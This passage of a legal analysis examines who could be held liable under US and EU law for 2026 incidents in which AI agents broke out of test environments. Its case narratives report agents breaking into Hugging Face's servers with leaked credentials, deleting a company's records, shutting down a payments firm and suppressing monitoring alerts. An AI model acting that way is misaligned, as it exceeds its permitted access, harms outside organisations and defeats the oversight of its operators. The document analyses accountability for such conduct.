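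Hugging Face could still benefit from the case. OpenAI might agree to compensate victims in a settlement, which can include terms that a judge could not impose. A judge can also order OpenAI to hand over documents it withheld from the attorney general, and some might become public. If the court decided a factual question against OpenAI after a full trial, Hugging Face might be able to rely on that finding in its own lawsuit.

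### Negligence and the problem of financial loss

Negligence is the most natural claim for an outsider, and OpenAI's own account would help Hugging Face prove carelessness. OpenAI acknowledges that the models were "operating under reduced safeguards", and it resumed its tests two days after taking a compromised system offline.

Much of the argument would be about what OpenAI could have foreseen. A claimant usually has to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not how it would happen. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone & Telegraph Co.* (1983), a car left the road and hit a man trapped in a telephone booth. The phone company argued it could not have foreseen a drunk driver doing this, but the California Supreme Court let the case go to a jury because a booth so close to a busy road might well be hit somehow. For OpenAI, the corresponding harm is that agents built to hack get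 online and attack somebody.

The state calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable". IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a think tank policy paper, cites media reports that OpenAI had heard warnings that its training approach could lead to incidents like this one. Hugging Face would need documents or witnesses to prove in court that OpenAI had heard them. Of the 80 incidents, only those OpenAI knew about before the break-in can show what it should have expected in July.

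OpenAI's public defence, that every major lab has met the same problem, could count against it in a negligence case because it suggests that the risk was well known. The same claim might also suggest that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but courts do not treat common practice as a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost the barges they were towing in a storm that their crews would have heard about on a working radio. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court still found the tugs unseaworthy, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

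Hugging Face's biggest difficulty is probably the kind of loss it suffered. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak from a gas storage site drove thousands of people out of a Los Angeles suburb, and local businesses lost their customers. The California Supreme Court rejected the businesses' negligence claims because their losses were purely economic. The court worried that it would have no sensible way to limit liability if everyone who lost money could sue.

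California makes an exception when the parties have a special relationship. In *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), an airport restaurant sued a contractor whose slow work on the heating and air conditioning had cost it business. The airport's owner had hired the contractor, but the work was on the restaurant's premises and was clearly going to affect it. OpenAI did not intend its tests to benefit or affect Hugging Face, so the exception would be hard to use.

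Hugging Face would do better to argue that it suffered property damage. The agents took full control of at least one machine, and Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines because it could no longer trust them. A judge might compare this to throwing away food that an intruder may have poisoned. OpenAI would reply that the hardware worked throughout. In *Intel Corp. v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court rejected Intel's trespass claim against a former employee who had sent thousands of unwanted emails to its staff, because the emails neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked. Code that takes control of a server is much more intrusive than Hamidi's emails.

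The company whose records Claude Opus 4.7 deleted has a better argument, but still an uncertain one. In *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire Insurance Co.* (2003), a California appeals court held that losing a database was not a "physical" loss under an insurance policy. A court deciding a negligence claim would not have to follow that interpretation of a policy, but the defendant would cite the case.

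The shops in the earlier example, which lost sales when an agent shut down the payments company Oakes for two days, are in the weakest position. They lost only revenue and suffered no property damage, so their situation is very similar to that of the businesses in the gas leak case.

### Whether the agents "went rogue"

The word "rogue" could influence how a court or regulator judges foreseeability. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that such words hide managers' decisions. They prefer to call the incident a conventional failure of safeguards, for which a company can be held accountable. They describe 64 days of such failures, from the first warning signs on May 26 to July 29, when OpenAI found a last copy of a model still running. OpenAI learned on July 20 that its agents were behind the break-in but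 did not shut down the research models until July 23.

They also warn that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour may end up building the company's defence for it. Hugging Face's lawyers would learn more by asking who approved the restart on July 7, and what that person had read about the previous weekend, than by asking why the agents focused so heavily on the scoring. Nguyen and colleagues mention that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Those researchers could be important witnesses.

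OpenAI can reply that some of the behaviour was hard to foresee, including the cooperation among hundreds of agents and their use of unknown flaws. The state itself says that the models "do not behave predictably". But OpenAI knew its models were unpredictable, and a company that can't predict what its agents will do has more reason to add a second barrier and stop at the first sign of trouble.

Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they write that there is no evidence the agents were uncontrollable, because the agents did get past limits that OpenAI wanted to enforce. But OpenAI could have switched off the tests after any of the earlier warnings, and that may be enough to establish negligence. It also makes surprise a weak defense for what happened on July 11.

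Larkfield, the hotel-software company in the earlier example, could argue more convincingly that the breakout surprised it. If it used an ordinary commercial model with the usual safeguards, set sensible limits, and had no warning before the first breakout, a jury could reasonably find that it did nothing wrong. Oakes would then recover nothing from it. This defence will get weaker as more incidents become public, because every operator can read about them.

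### California's AB 316

Under AB 316, a California law in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST relies on this law to answer the argument that the agents, not OpenAI, did the hacking.

The defence that AB 316 removes has some basis in ordinary liability law. If a careless company sets events in motion and an independent person then does something nobody could have expected, a court may decide that the company is not responsible for the resulting harm. AB 316 stops a company from treating its agent as that independent person. It applies to Larkfield as much as to OpenAI, because Larkfield used the agent. A host that only rented out the machines could argue that it did not develop, modify or use the agent.

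The claimant still has to prove everything else. The law allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. Larkfield therefore could not argue that the agent did it, but it could argue that no reasonable company would have expected this from an agent with these limits. The two arguments overlap a good deal, so judges will have to decide when a defendant is repeating the forbidden one in different words.

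AB 316 also does not remove the need to prove knowledge or intent where a claim requires it. OpenAI could probably still say that no employee knew about the break-in while it was happening, because that denies knowledge rather than blaming the AI. The law refers to harm to the claimant, and LASST's own harm is staff time. OpenAI could argue that LASST chose to spend that time, so the agents did not cause the loss.

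### An employer's liability for its "agents"

An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit at work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. If the same rule covered AI agents, Hugging Face would not need to prove that OpenAI's managers were careless. It would also have a good argument that the break-in was part of the job, because the agents were trying to do well on a task OpenAI had given them, and an employer can be liable when an overeager employee breaks a rule to get the work done.

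Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another person's wrong, but software cannot owe anybody a duty of care, so it cannot commit negligence for its operator to answer for. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. If the program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated, the user's liability is the same as for any other faulty tool. The word "agent" is confusing here because in law it means a person who acts on another's behalf.

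A court could extend the rule by analogy, but it would have to decide what counts as a wrong by a machine. It might compare the agent with a careful human doing the same job, and hold the operator liable when the agent falls short. This comparison works tolerably for an agent that deletes the wrong records, but is harder to apply to 700 agents that each contributed a small step to a break-in. An outsider can mention this theory in a complaint, but shouldn't rely on it while no clear American precedent applies it to software.

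### Computer-access laws and the need for knowledge

The computer crime laws fit Hugging Face's losses best. California's version, which LASST cites, lets the owner of a computer sue for compensation, including the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered or deleted anything. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also covers the cost of responding to an intrusion, as long as losses reach $5,000 in a year. Since owners can recover the cost of an investigation under these laws, the rule against recovering purely economic losses matters much less.

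These laws are hard to apply because they depend on the company's state of mind. California's law covers someone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission or causes such access, and the federal law generally requires intentional access. Congress also barred civil claims under the federal law for negligent software design. Neither law covers a company that built a bad test environment and didn't expect its agent to break out.

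According to Lotz, LASST tries to get around this by alleging both that the agents themselves acted knowingly and that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or in "willful blindness". Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* likewise reports LASST's claim that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control.

Bot Mutiny reports that LASST quotes a METR finding that supports the claim about the agents: some of them called their conduct "out of scope and unethical" in their reasoning. But if a program is only an instrument, its reasoning may not count as anyone's knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues, who want OpenAI held responsible for the incident, argue that a model's outputs do not reflect any knowledge or intent of its own. If a judge agreed with them, LASST would lose its easiest way to prove that OpenAI knew.

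The claim about employees depends on what they knew and when. The US Supreme Court set a demanding test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. The defendant must have believed that a fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Neither carelessness nor recklessness is enough. OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the break-in, but to meet the test, LASST would need evidence that somebody thought it highly probable that the agents were entering other companies' computers and deliberately avoided finding out.

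OpenAI's teams also knew different things. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury attribute the combined knowledge of several employees to the bank. Other courts have been reluctant to do this when a law requires intent. If a court refused to combine what OpenAI's teams knew, the company would benefit from their poor communication, and companies would have less reason to share warnings internally.

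Hugging Face has time to wait for more evidence. California's law allows three years for a civil claim and the federal law allows two, so the earlier of these deadlines falls in July 2028.

### Defective products and dangerous activities

Under strict liability, an outsider would not have to prove carelessness. In California, the seller of a defective product can be liable to bystanders as well as to the buyer. The state's supreme court established this in *Elmore v. American Motors Corp.* (1969), in which a car with a faulty drive shaft hit another vehicle. Oakes could therefore try to sue the developer of Larkfield's model, even though Oakes never bought anything from it.

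Oakes would have to show that the model is a product and that it is defective. Courts have recently become more willing to treat an AI application as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app's design to proceed. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), an individual brings two strict product liability claims against OpenAI, for defective design and failure to warn, and several negligence claims.

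LASST and the state rely on neither theory, and Hugging Face would probably have little success with product liability. Strict product liability generally applies to things a company has put on the market, and OpenAI used the research model only internally. OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the break-in, but OpenAI was testing a version with reduced safeguards that no customer had bought. Hugging Face would also face the economic loss problem again, because product liability covers injury and damage to other property, but a claimant who has lost only money usually can't recover under it.

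Liability for abnormally dangerous activities has a different obstacle. American courts traditionally reserve it for activities like blasting, where a serious risk remains even when everyone is careful. An outsider could argue that running hundreds of hacking agents without their usual safeguards also qualifies, because the work is unusual, the possible damage is large, and almost all the victims are strangers.

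OpenAI's own statements make strict liability harder to argue. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have caught the agents in time. If so, reasonable care could have prevented the harm, and courts treat that as a reason to apply negligence instead. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), about 4,000 gallons of a toxic chemical leaked from a rail car near Chicago. The appeals court refused to apply strict liability because the leak seemed to result from careless maintenance rather than an unavoidable danger of shipping the chemical.

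The better an outsider proves carelessness, the weaker this claim becomes. An outsider can plead negligence and this claim in the alternative, and many would, but a jury is unlikely to accept both that a simple precaution would have stopped the agents and that no reasonable precaution could have. The claim would be stronger if several labs took every sensible precaution and breakouts still happened. Even then, a court that followed the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* would look for a high risk of physical harm, and stolen credentials don't fit that requirement well.

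### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as the right to clean water or passable roads. The state will have to show that OpenAI's testing interfered with such a right. It can point to the number of organisations affected and to a continuing danger. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. OpenAI can reply that a break-in at one company is a private harm, and that a series of such harms doesn't amount to a public nuisance.

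Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a California appeals court largely upheld an order that made three companies pay into a fund to remove lead paint from homes, because they had promoted the paint while knowing it was dangerous. They later settled for $305 million. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. OpenAI could not rely directly on the Oklahoma ruling, because it sold nothing to Hugging Face.

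A fund like the one in the paint case pays to remove a hazard and does not compensate people for what they have already lost. If California won a similar order, the money might go towards protecting software platforms from AI agents, which would be close to Delangue's request for $100 million of computing for defensive work. The money would not cover Hugging Face's July expenses.

Hugging Face could bring a public nuisance claim only if its injury differed in kind from the public's. It could show this fairly easily, since few others had to rebuild their servers. But it would also have to prove interference with a public right, so a nuisance claim would be an indirect way to recover its cleanup costs.

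### What a host owes to outsiders

American law generally doesn't require a company to protect strangers from the actions of others. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court confirmed that such a duty normally exists only if there is a special relationship or the defendant helped create the danger. A host has a contract with its tenant but no relationship with the tenant's victims. An outsider would therefore have difficulty suing Modal or AWS merely for renting out a machine that an agent later used in an attack.

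A specific warning could change this. Suppose Oakes traces the attack to a host's machines on a Monday and sends the host its evidence, but the host leaves the machines running until Thursday. Oakes can argue that the host knowingly kept supplying the machines used in the attack. If Oakes lost $150,000 before the warning and $250,000 afterwards, the host's inaction could have caused only the later loss.

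Trademark law offers a loose precedent for holding a host liable. In *Louis Vuitton Malletier v. Akanoc Solutions* (2011), a hosting business kept serving websites that sold counterfeit goods despite Louis Vuitton's repeated complaints. A federal appeals court upheld its liability for contributing to the infringement, with damages of $10.8 million. By contrast, the US Supreme Court held in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack just by offering the attackers' group the same services as everyone else. That case concerned a federal anti-terrorism law, but the Court drew on general principles of liability for helping a wrongdoer. A host could rely on the ruling unless it gave the tenant more active help or ignored a clear warning about a particular attack.

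An outsider might also blame the host's product design, such as Modal's option to open a container without a login. Hugging Face would need to show that a reasonable host would have restricted that option or not offered it, and Modal could answer that the customer had to opt in.

### Careless fellow tenants

A tenant that leaves its application open to strangers contributes more directly to the harm than the host does. California's courts have dealt with a similar problem in cases about unlocked vehicles. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), a driver left her car unlocked with the key in it, and a thief took it and injured a motorcyclist. The California Supreme Court held that she owed the motorcyclist no duty to prevent this. In *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), the same court allowed the owners of a bulldozer to be held liable after they left it unlocked overnight. Some young men started it, couldn't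 stop it and abandoned it, and it did considerable damage. The court thought the owners had a duty to lock the bulldozer because it attracted curious people and was dangerous when out of control.

The Modal customer's application is somewhere between the two. It was more likely to be misused than a parked car, but a small online computer is not especially dangerous in itself. A court might find that the customer was careless but that its carelessness made little difference to Hugging Face, because the agents might easily have found another computer.

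The case is weaker still against people who only left a password where others could find it. OpenAI's technical report identifies other third parties whose publicly exposed credentials helped the agents in the attack. Making them all liable for the break-in at Hugging Face would spread liability very widely, and most would not have known that their account could help in an attack on another company.

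In California, a claimant with purely economic damages can normally collect the full amount from any one of the defendants who share liability. A careless tenant found only 10% at fault could therefore have to pay the full amount if the main culprit had no money. This is unlikely with OpenAI as the main defendant, but it could easily happen if the agent belonged to a small operator like Larkfield.

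### Hugging Face's own security lapses

OpenAI would argue that Hugging Face should have had better security. The agents used leaked Hugging Face credentials and then exploited server flaws that the company has since fixed. Bot Mutiny, relaying LASST's complaint, says the agents went from running code in one small part of the system to controlling machines across several clusters in under 13 hours. A jury might think a well-protected platform would have slowed them down more.

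California reduces a victim's damages in proportion to the victim's share of the fault. Suppose Hugging Face proves a $5 million loss, and the jury assigns 70% of the fault to OpenAI, 10% to Modal's customer and 20% to Hugging Face. Hugging Face can recover $4 million, all of it from OpenAI, which can then seek $500,000 from Modal's customer.

The result could be very different in other states. In Texas, a claimant who is more than 50% at fault gets nothing. In Virginia, Maryland, North Carolina and Alabama, almost any carelessness by the claimant can defeat a negligence claim. Under Virginia law, the same 20% share of fault would cost Hugging Face the entire $5 million. An outsider that can choose where to sue should check which rule would apply before filing.

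The jury would, however, compare Hugging Face with a reasonable platform of its kind, not a perfectly secure one, and few platforms in July 2026 had prepared for hundreds of capable agents working together. OpenAI would also have to argue that Hugging Face should have anticipated an attack that OpenAI says it didn't foresee itself.

Courts are also generally less willing to reduce damages when the defendant acted on purpose. If Hugging Face could prove that OpenAI knowingly caused the access, it would recover its investigation costs under the computer crime law and probably avoid most of the argument about its own security. A leaked key doesn't give a stranger permission to use it. A victim that discovers an intrusion must still take reasonable steps to limit the damage. If it left a stolen key active for another month, it could not expect the defendant to pay for the damage done in that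 month.

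## What European law adds

From December 9, 2026, European Union rules entitle a private person harmed by defective software to compensation from its maker, without having to prove carelessness. This right does not extend to companies, which bore most of the known losses from the 2026 breakouts and still have to rely on their own country's fault rules. The EU's AI Act allows large fines against developers, but the victims get none of the money.

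### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, counts software as a product, even if customers only use it over the internet, and counts the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public can reasonably expect. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

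A victim can sue the manufacturer of the whole product and the maker of a defective component, and can collect the full amount from either. If one company sells an agent built on another company's defective model, both companies are liable. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

A company that develops a product for its own use is also a manufacturer. If Larkfield, the hotel-software company in the earlier example, were German and had built its own agent, it could be liable to private victims even if it had not been careless. If it had bought a finished agent and only adjusted the settings, the seller would probably be liable instead.

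Hosts' liability is less clear. The directive does not cover services as such, but it covers software supplied as a service and digital services that form part of a product. A host could well be a defendant if its isolation software failed, but probably not if the machines it rented out worked properly.

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but gets some help:

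- Once the claimant has a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction, or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Nobody has to explain the inner workings of the model.

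The defendant can rebut each presumption. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, or that it never placed the product on the EU market or put it into service there. OpenAI could use the second defence for the research model that led the Hugging Face break-in, because it never sold that model.

Neither a contract nor a cap in national law can limit what the manufacturer owes the injured person. Contracts can still affect how the companies divide the cost among themselves. For example, a manufacturer that uses a small software firm's component may agree not to seek reimbursement from that firm.

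### Late national laws

Member states have to write the directive into national law by December 9 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). Germany's new rules take effect that day and cover claims for lost data (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria is late. Its government finished consulting on a draft on November 12 but had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4 (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

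A person generally cannot enforce an untransposed directive against a private company. Until Austria transposes the new directive, a victim there would have to use the old product liability law, which courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The victim might also have a claim against the Austrian state for the delay.

The old rules also continue to cover products already on the market. An agent released in November 2026 stays under them unless someone later modifies it substantially, in a way that increases the risk or creates a new one. A routine update would not bring it under the new rules.

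### Two victims of the same breakout

Suppose a German hotel runs an agent that it bought after the deadline. A defect lets the agent break into a photo-storage company's servers, where it deletes the family pictures of Mira, a private customer, and copies her address. Mira pays a specialist €900 to recover the pictures. The storage company spends €400,000 rebuilding its servers.

| Loss | Mira | Storage company |
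|---|---|---|
| Deleted files | Recovery costs from the agent's manufacturer, without proof of fault | National fault rules |
| Copied personal data | Compensation under data protection law, if someone broke that law | May have to compensate Mira |
| Rebuilt servers | No loss | National fault rules |

Mira can claim the whole €900. If the storage company had a backup and restored the pictures for free, she would have no financial loss to claim. If she also used the pictures for work as a photographer, the directive would not cover them, because it excludes data with any professional use. It would still cover a laptop that she used for both work and private purposes. The directive also doesn't cover a loss of money alone. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses this limit for companies that sell agents. If the agent had sent €900 of Mira's money to a stranger, she would need another legal basis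 for her claim.

The copied address falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Mira's most obvious defendant is the storage company, which is itself a victim. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), a case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a break-in does not by itself prove poor security, but that the organisation must prove its security was appropriate. The court also held that a person's fear that someone will misuse the data can count as damage.

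The amounts per person can be small. In a 2024 case about data taken from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of one's data is enough to claim compensation, and suggested that €100 might be appropriate. If the storage company's security was inadequate and 50,000 customers each received €100, the company would owe €5 million, far more than it spent on its servers.

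### What the company has to prove

The storage company gets nothing under the directive, which compensates only people. It has to sue under national law, and EU courts normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred.

In Germany, the Civil Code makes a careless party liable for harm to certain protected interests, including health and property, but not for purely financial loss. In 1995, an appeals court in Karlsruhe treated the corruption of data on a computer as property damage, which would help a company that owns its disks. A company that rents its storage has a weaker property claim, because the disks belong to the host. It could argue that the agent interfered with its business, but German courts require the interference to be aimed at that business. German laws against hacking generally require intent.

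A French company would probably have an easier case. French law makes anyone whose fault causes damage liable for it, and its courts compensate financial losses that are certain and direct. A company in Lyon could therefore recover the full €400,000, while a company in Munich might recover only part of it.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made such claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the directive in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

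The withdrawal probably matters less for breakouts than it might seem. The claimant would still have had to prove fault, and an ordinary office agent might not have counted as high-risk, so the disclosure rule might not have applied. But the storage company is now left with national evidence rules, which are fairly narrow in Germany. If an American developer holds the records, the company could ask a US court to order their release for use in the European case.

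### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act regulates AI developers and users but gives victims no general right to damages. Its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind most agents, have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control and cyberattacks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. They must also report serious incidents.

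Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers the office can use in sequence: demanding documents and information, evaluating the model, and requesting changes. Those changes can include restricting a model's sale or withdrawing it from the market, according to the legal text reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*.

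If the Commission finds that a developer acted intentionally or negligently, it can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. A lawyer told The Next Web that refusing to provide information is punishable on its own.

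Such fines normally go into the EU budget. Even if the break-in at the storage company led to a €600 million fine, the company would have to bring its own claim for its €400,000. But the Commission's decision might help that claim, because it could contain evidence of carelessness that an outsider would struggle to find.

### Whether the Act covers internal tests

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market or put into service. The breakouts at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during tests, so the companies could argue that the Act did not apply.

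Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, takes that view. He told Euronews that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays his comments and those of an unnamed Commission official, who said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market.

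The wording of the exemption fits the official's position poorly, though the position makes practical sense. The exemption depends on what the developer was doing, and a test does not obviously stop being a test when it goes wrong. The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but it defines such testing as a way of gathering data about how a system performs its intended purpose, which hardly describes an accident.

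The Commission has better arguments. Weil, a law firm, explains in *Are you a GPAI model provider* that a model used only internally generally falls outside the Act, provided it is not essential to a product or service and does not affect individuals' rights. OpenAI's agents used strangers' accounts and opened customers' datasets, so it would be hard to claim that nobody's rights were affected. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) identifies four readings of the Act that would cover internal use, along with several objections, and treats the research exemption as particularly complex.

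A test is also harder to describe as pre-market research when customers can already buy one of the models involved. They could already buy GPT-5.6 Sol, though not the version OpenAI tested. The Commission would have a weaker case if an incident involved only an unreleased model. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the July incident but might not require reports of future ones.

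If the narrow reading prevails, the Act won't apply to some of the riskiest moments in a model's development, when its developer has removed the safeguards to see what it can do.

### The planned investigations

Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was already in talks with both companies on July 31. The companies handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. One topic of the requests was whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

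Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report of December 4 summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has asked whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies, and it has not found that either company broke the law.

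The companies could also argue that a fine over the Hugging Face break-in would be retroactive. The break-in happened in July, when the developers' duties were already in force, but the Commission's power to fine developers took effect on August 2. A fine for a misleading answer to a later Commission request would not raise that problem.

### Security duties for hosts

Cloud hosts have duties of their own under NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive. It generally covers hosts with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in annual turnover, including foreign hosts that offer services in the EU. Covered hosts must take proportionate measures to manage security risks to their systems and limit the effects of incidents on customers and other services.

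After a significant incident, a host must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month. An incident can be significant because of the damage it could do to other people or companies, even if the host loses little.

These duties mainly concern the host's own services. If an agent gets through the barrier between two tenants, the host clearly has an incident. If the agent instead uses an application that a tenant left open, as happened at Modal, the host could argue that its service worked as intended. NIS2 doesn't clearly require the host to monitor every tenant's agent.

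For large hosts, member states must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Again, the victims do not receive the money. The host's report goes to the authorities, and its duty to warn covers its own customers, so an outsider may not hear about the incident from the host. An outsider that does find out could cite the host's breach of NIS2 as evidence of carelessness, but national law determines how much that helps.

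### When a German court strikes out a cap

German law makes it hard for a host to rely on a low liability cap in its standard terms, even against another business. The Civil Code invalidates standard terms that unreasonably disadvantage the other side. Courts generally don't let a company use standard terms to limit its liability for gross negligence. If a company breaches an essential duty through ordinary negligence, it can cap its liability no lower than the foreseeable damage typical of such a contract.

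Suppose Larkfield is German and pays a German host €30,000 a year, and the host's liability is capped at the same amount. The host carelessly fails to keep its tenants apart, Larkfield's agent gets out, and Larkfield has to pay an outsider €400,000. Keeping tenants apart is probably an essential duty, and damage well above €30,000 is foreseeable if the host fails to do it. A court could therefore strike out the cap. German courts don't replace an invalid cap with a higher, lawful one, so the host could owe the €400,000, less a share for any fault of Larkfield's.

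The host can avoid this review by negotiating the cap individually, but it must be genuinely willing to change the clause. Even then, it cannot exclude liability for intentional harm in advance.

A host can more easily avoid the German rules on standard terms by choosing another country's law. Luxembourg law normally governs AWS's contracts with German customers, so the German rules would generally not apply to those contracts. A tenant therefore has the best chance of escaping a liability cap if it rents from a German host under German law.

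Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has invalidated certain unfair terms about data that one company imposes on another in any member state, including limits on liability for gross negligence or intentional acts. But a term counts as imposed only if the other company tried to negotiate it and failed. A tenant that accepts its host's terms online without asking for a change may lose this protection.

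## Whether passing on the loss weakens care

Economic theory predicts that a firm will take too little care if somebody else bears the loss it could have prevented. Researchers have measured this effect in other areas, including pollution, but nobody appears to have measured it for cloud contracts. The history of two large cloud breaches is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove it.

### Two precautions worth paying for

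Suppose Larkfield, the hotel-software company in the earlier example, runs an agent that could break out and cost Oakes, the outsider, $10 million. Without precautions, the chance of this is 2% a year, so the expected loss is $200,000 a year. Larkfield could spend $60,000 a year on tighter containment, and its host could spend $20,000 a year on safer default settings.

| Precautions | Yearly chance | Expected loss | Cost of precautions | Total |
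|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Host's defaults only | 1% | $100,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| Larkfield's containment only | 0.5% | $50,000 | $60,000 | $110,000 |
| Both | 0.25% | $25,000 | $80,000 | $105,000 |

The total is lowest if both firms act. With Larkfield's containment in place, the host's defaults cost $20,000 and prevent $25,000 of expected losses. The added benefit is small because the two measures would stop many of the same breakouts.

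*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) suggests putting the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. It isn't obvious who that is here. Acting alone, the host prevents $5 of expected losses for every dollar it spends and Larkfield prevents only $2.50, but Larkfield's measure leaves the lower total of spending and expected losses. The choice between them matters little, though. The total is $5,000 above the best result if only Larkfield acts, $15,000 above if only the host acts, and $95,000 above if neither does. So a court could pick the wrong firm and still achieve most of the benefit, provided that firm responds.

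When it is unclear who the cheapest avoider is, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on the party that can most easily bargain with the others to correct a mistake. The host is a good candidate because it already has a contract with Larkfield and could offer a discount for well-tested containment. Oakes is the worst candidate, since it may not know that either firm exists.

### Why neither firm acts

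A firm can't lose more than it owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the $100,000 liability exactly like one of $30,000. If Larkfield has $2 million in assets, it will likewise treat a $10 million liability for the breakout like one of $2 million.

A rich tenant may also take too little care if its victims rarely make it pay. Some victims won't notice the breakout, as happened with the organisations that Anthropic's models entered, and others will decide a lawsuit isn't worth the trouble. Suppose a rich tenant pays in 30% of cases. The host owes at most $300,000 under its liability cap.

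| Firm | Expected payment without its precaution | Expected payment with it | Saving | Cost of the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield, with $2 million | $40,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Rich tenant that pays in 30% of cases | $60,000 | $15,000 | $45,000 | $60,000 |
| Host with a $300,000 cap | $6,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $20,000 |

None of them saves enough to pay for its precaution. The table assumes that the other firm does nothing, that the tenant owes damages even if it was careful, and that Oakes can't successfully sue the host directly. If the other firm did act, Larkfield's savings would fall to $15,000 and the host's to $750.

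Containment would pay for itself only if Larkfield had at least $4 million at stake. The rich tenant would have to pay in at least 40% of cases, and the host's cap would have to be at least $2 million.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan write in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that economists used to treat a tenant that can't pay and a tenant that escapes liability as the same problem. They separate the two. The difference matters because raising damages by a third would bring the rich tenant's saving up to $60,000 but would not affect Larkfield, which already stands to lose everything it has.

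Negligence law gives a somewhat stronger incentive than the table suggests, because a tenant that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Shavell finds that firms with limited assets behave better under negligence than under strict liability for this reason. If a court would accept the $60,000 containment as reasonable care, paying for it would save Larkfield the whole $40,000. That is still less than the containment costs, so Larkfield, with $2 million, has no financial reason to act. The assets it would need before acting fall from $4 million to $3 million. The rich tenant would save exactly $60,000 and break even.

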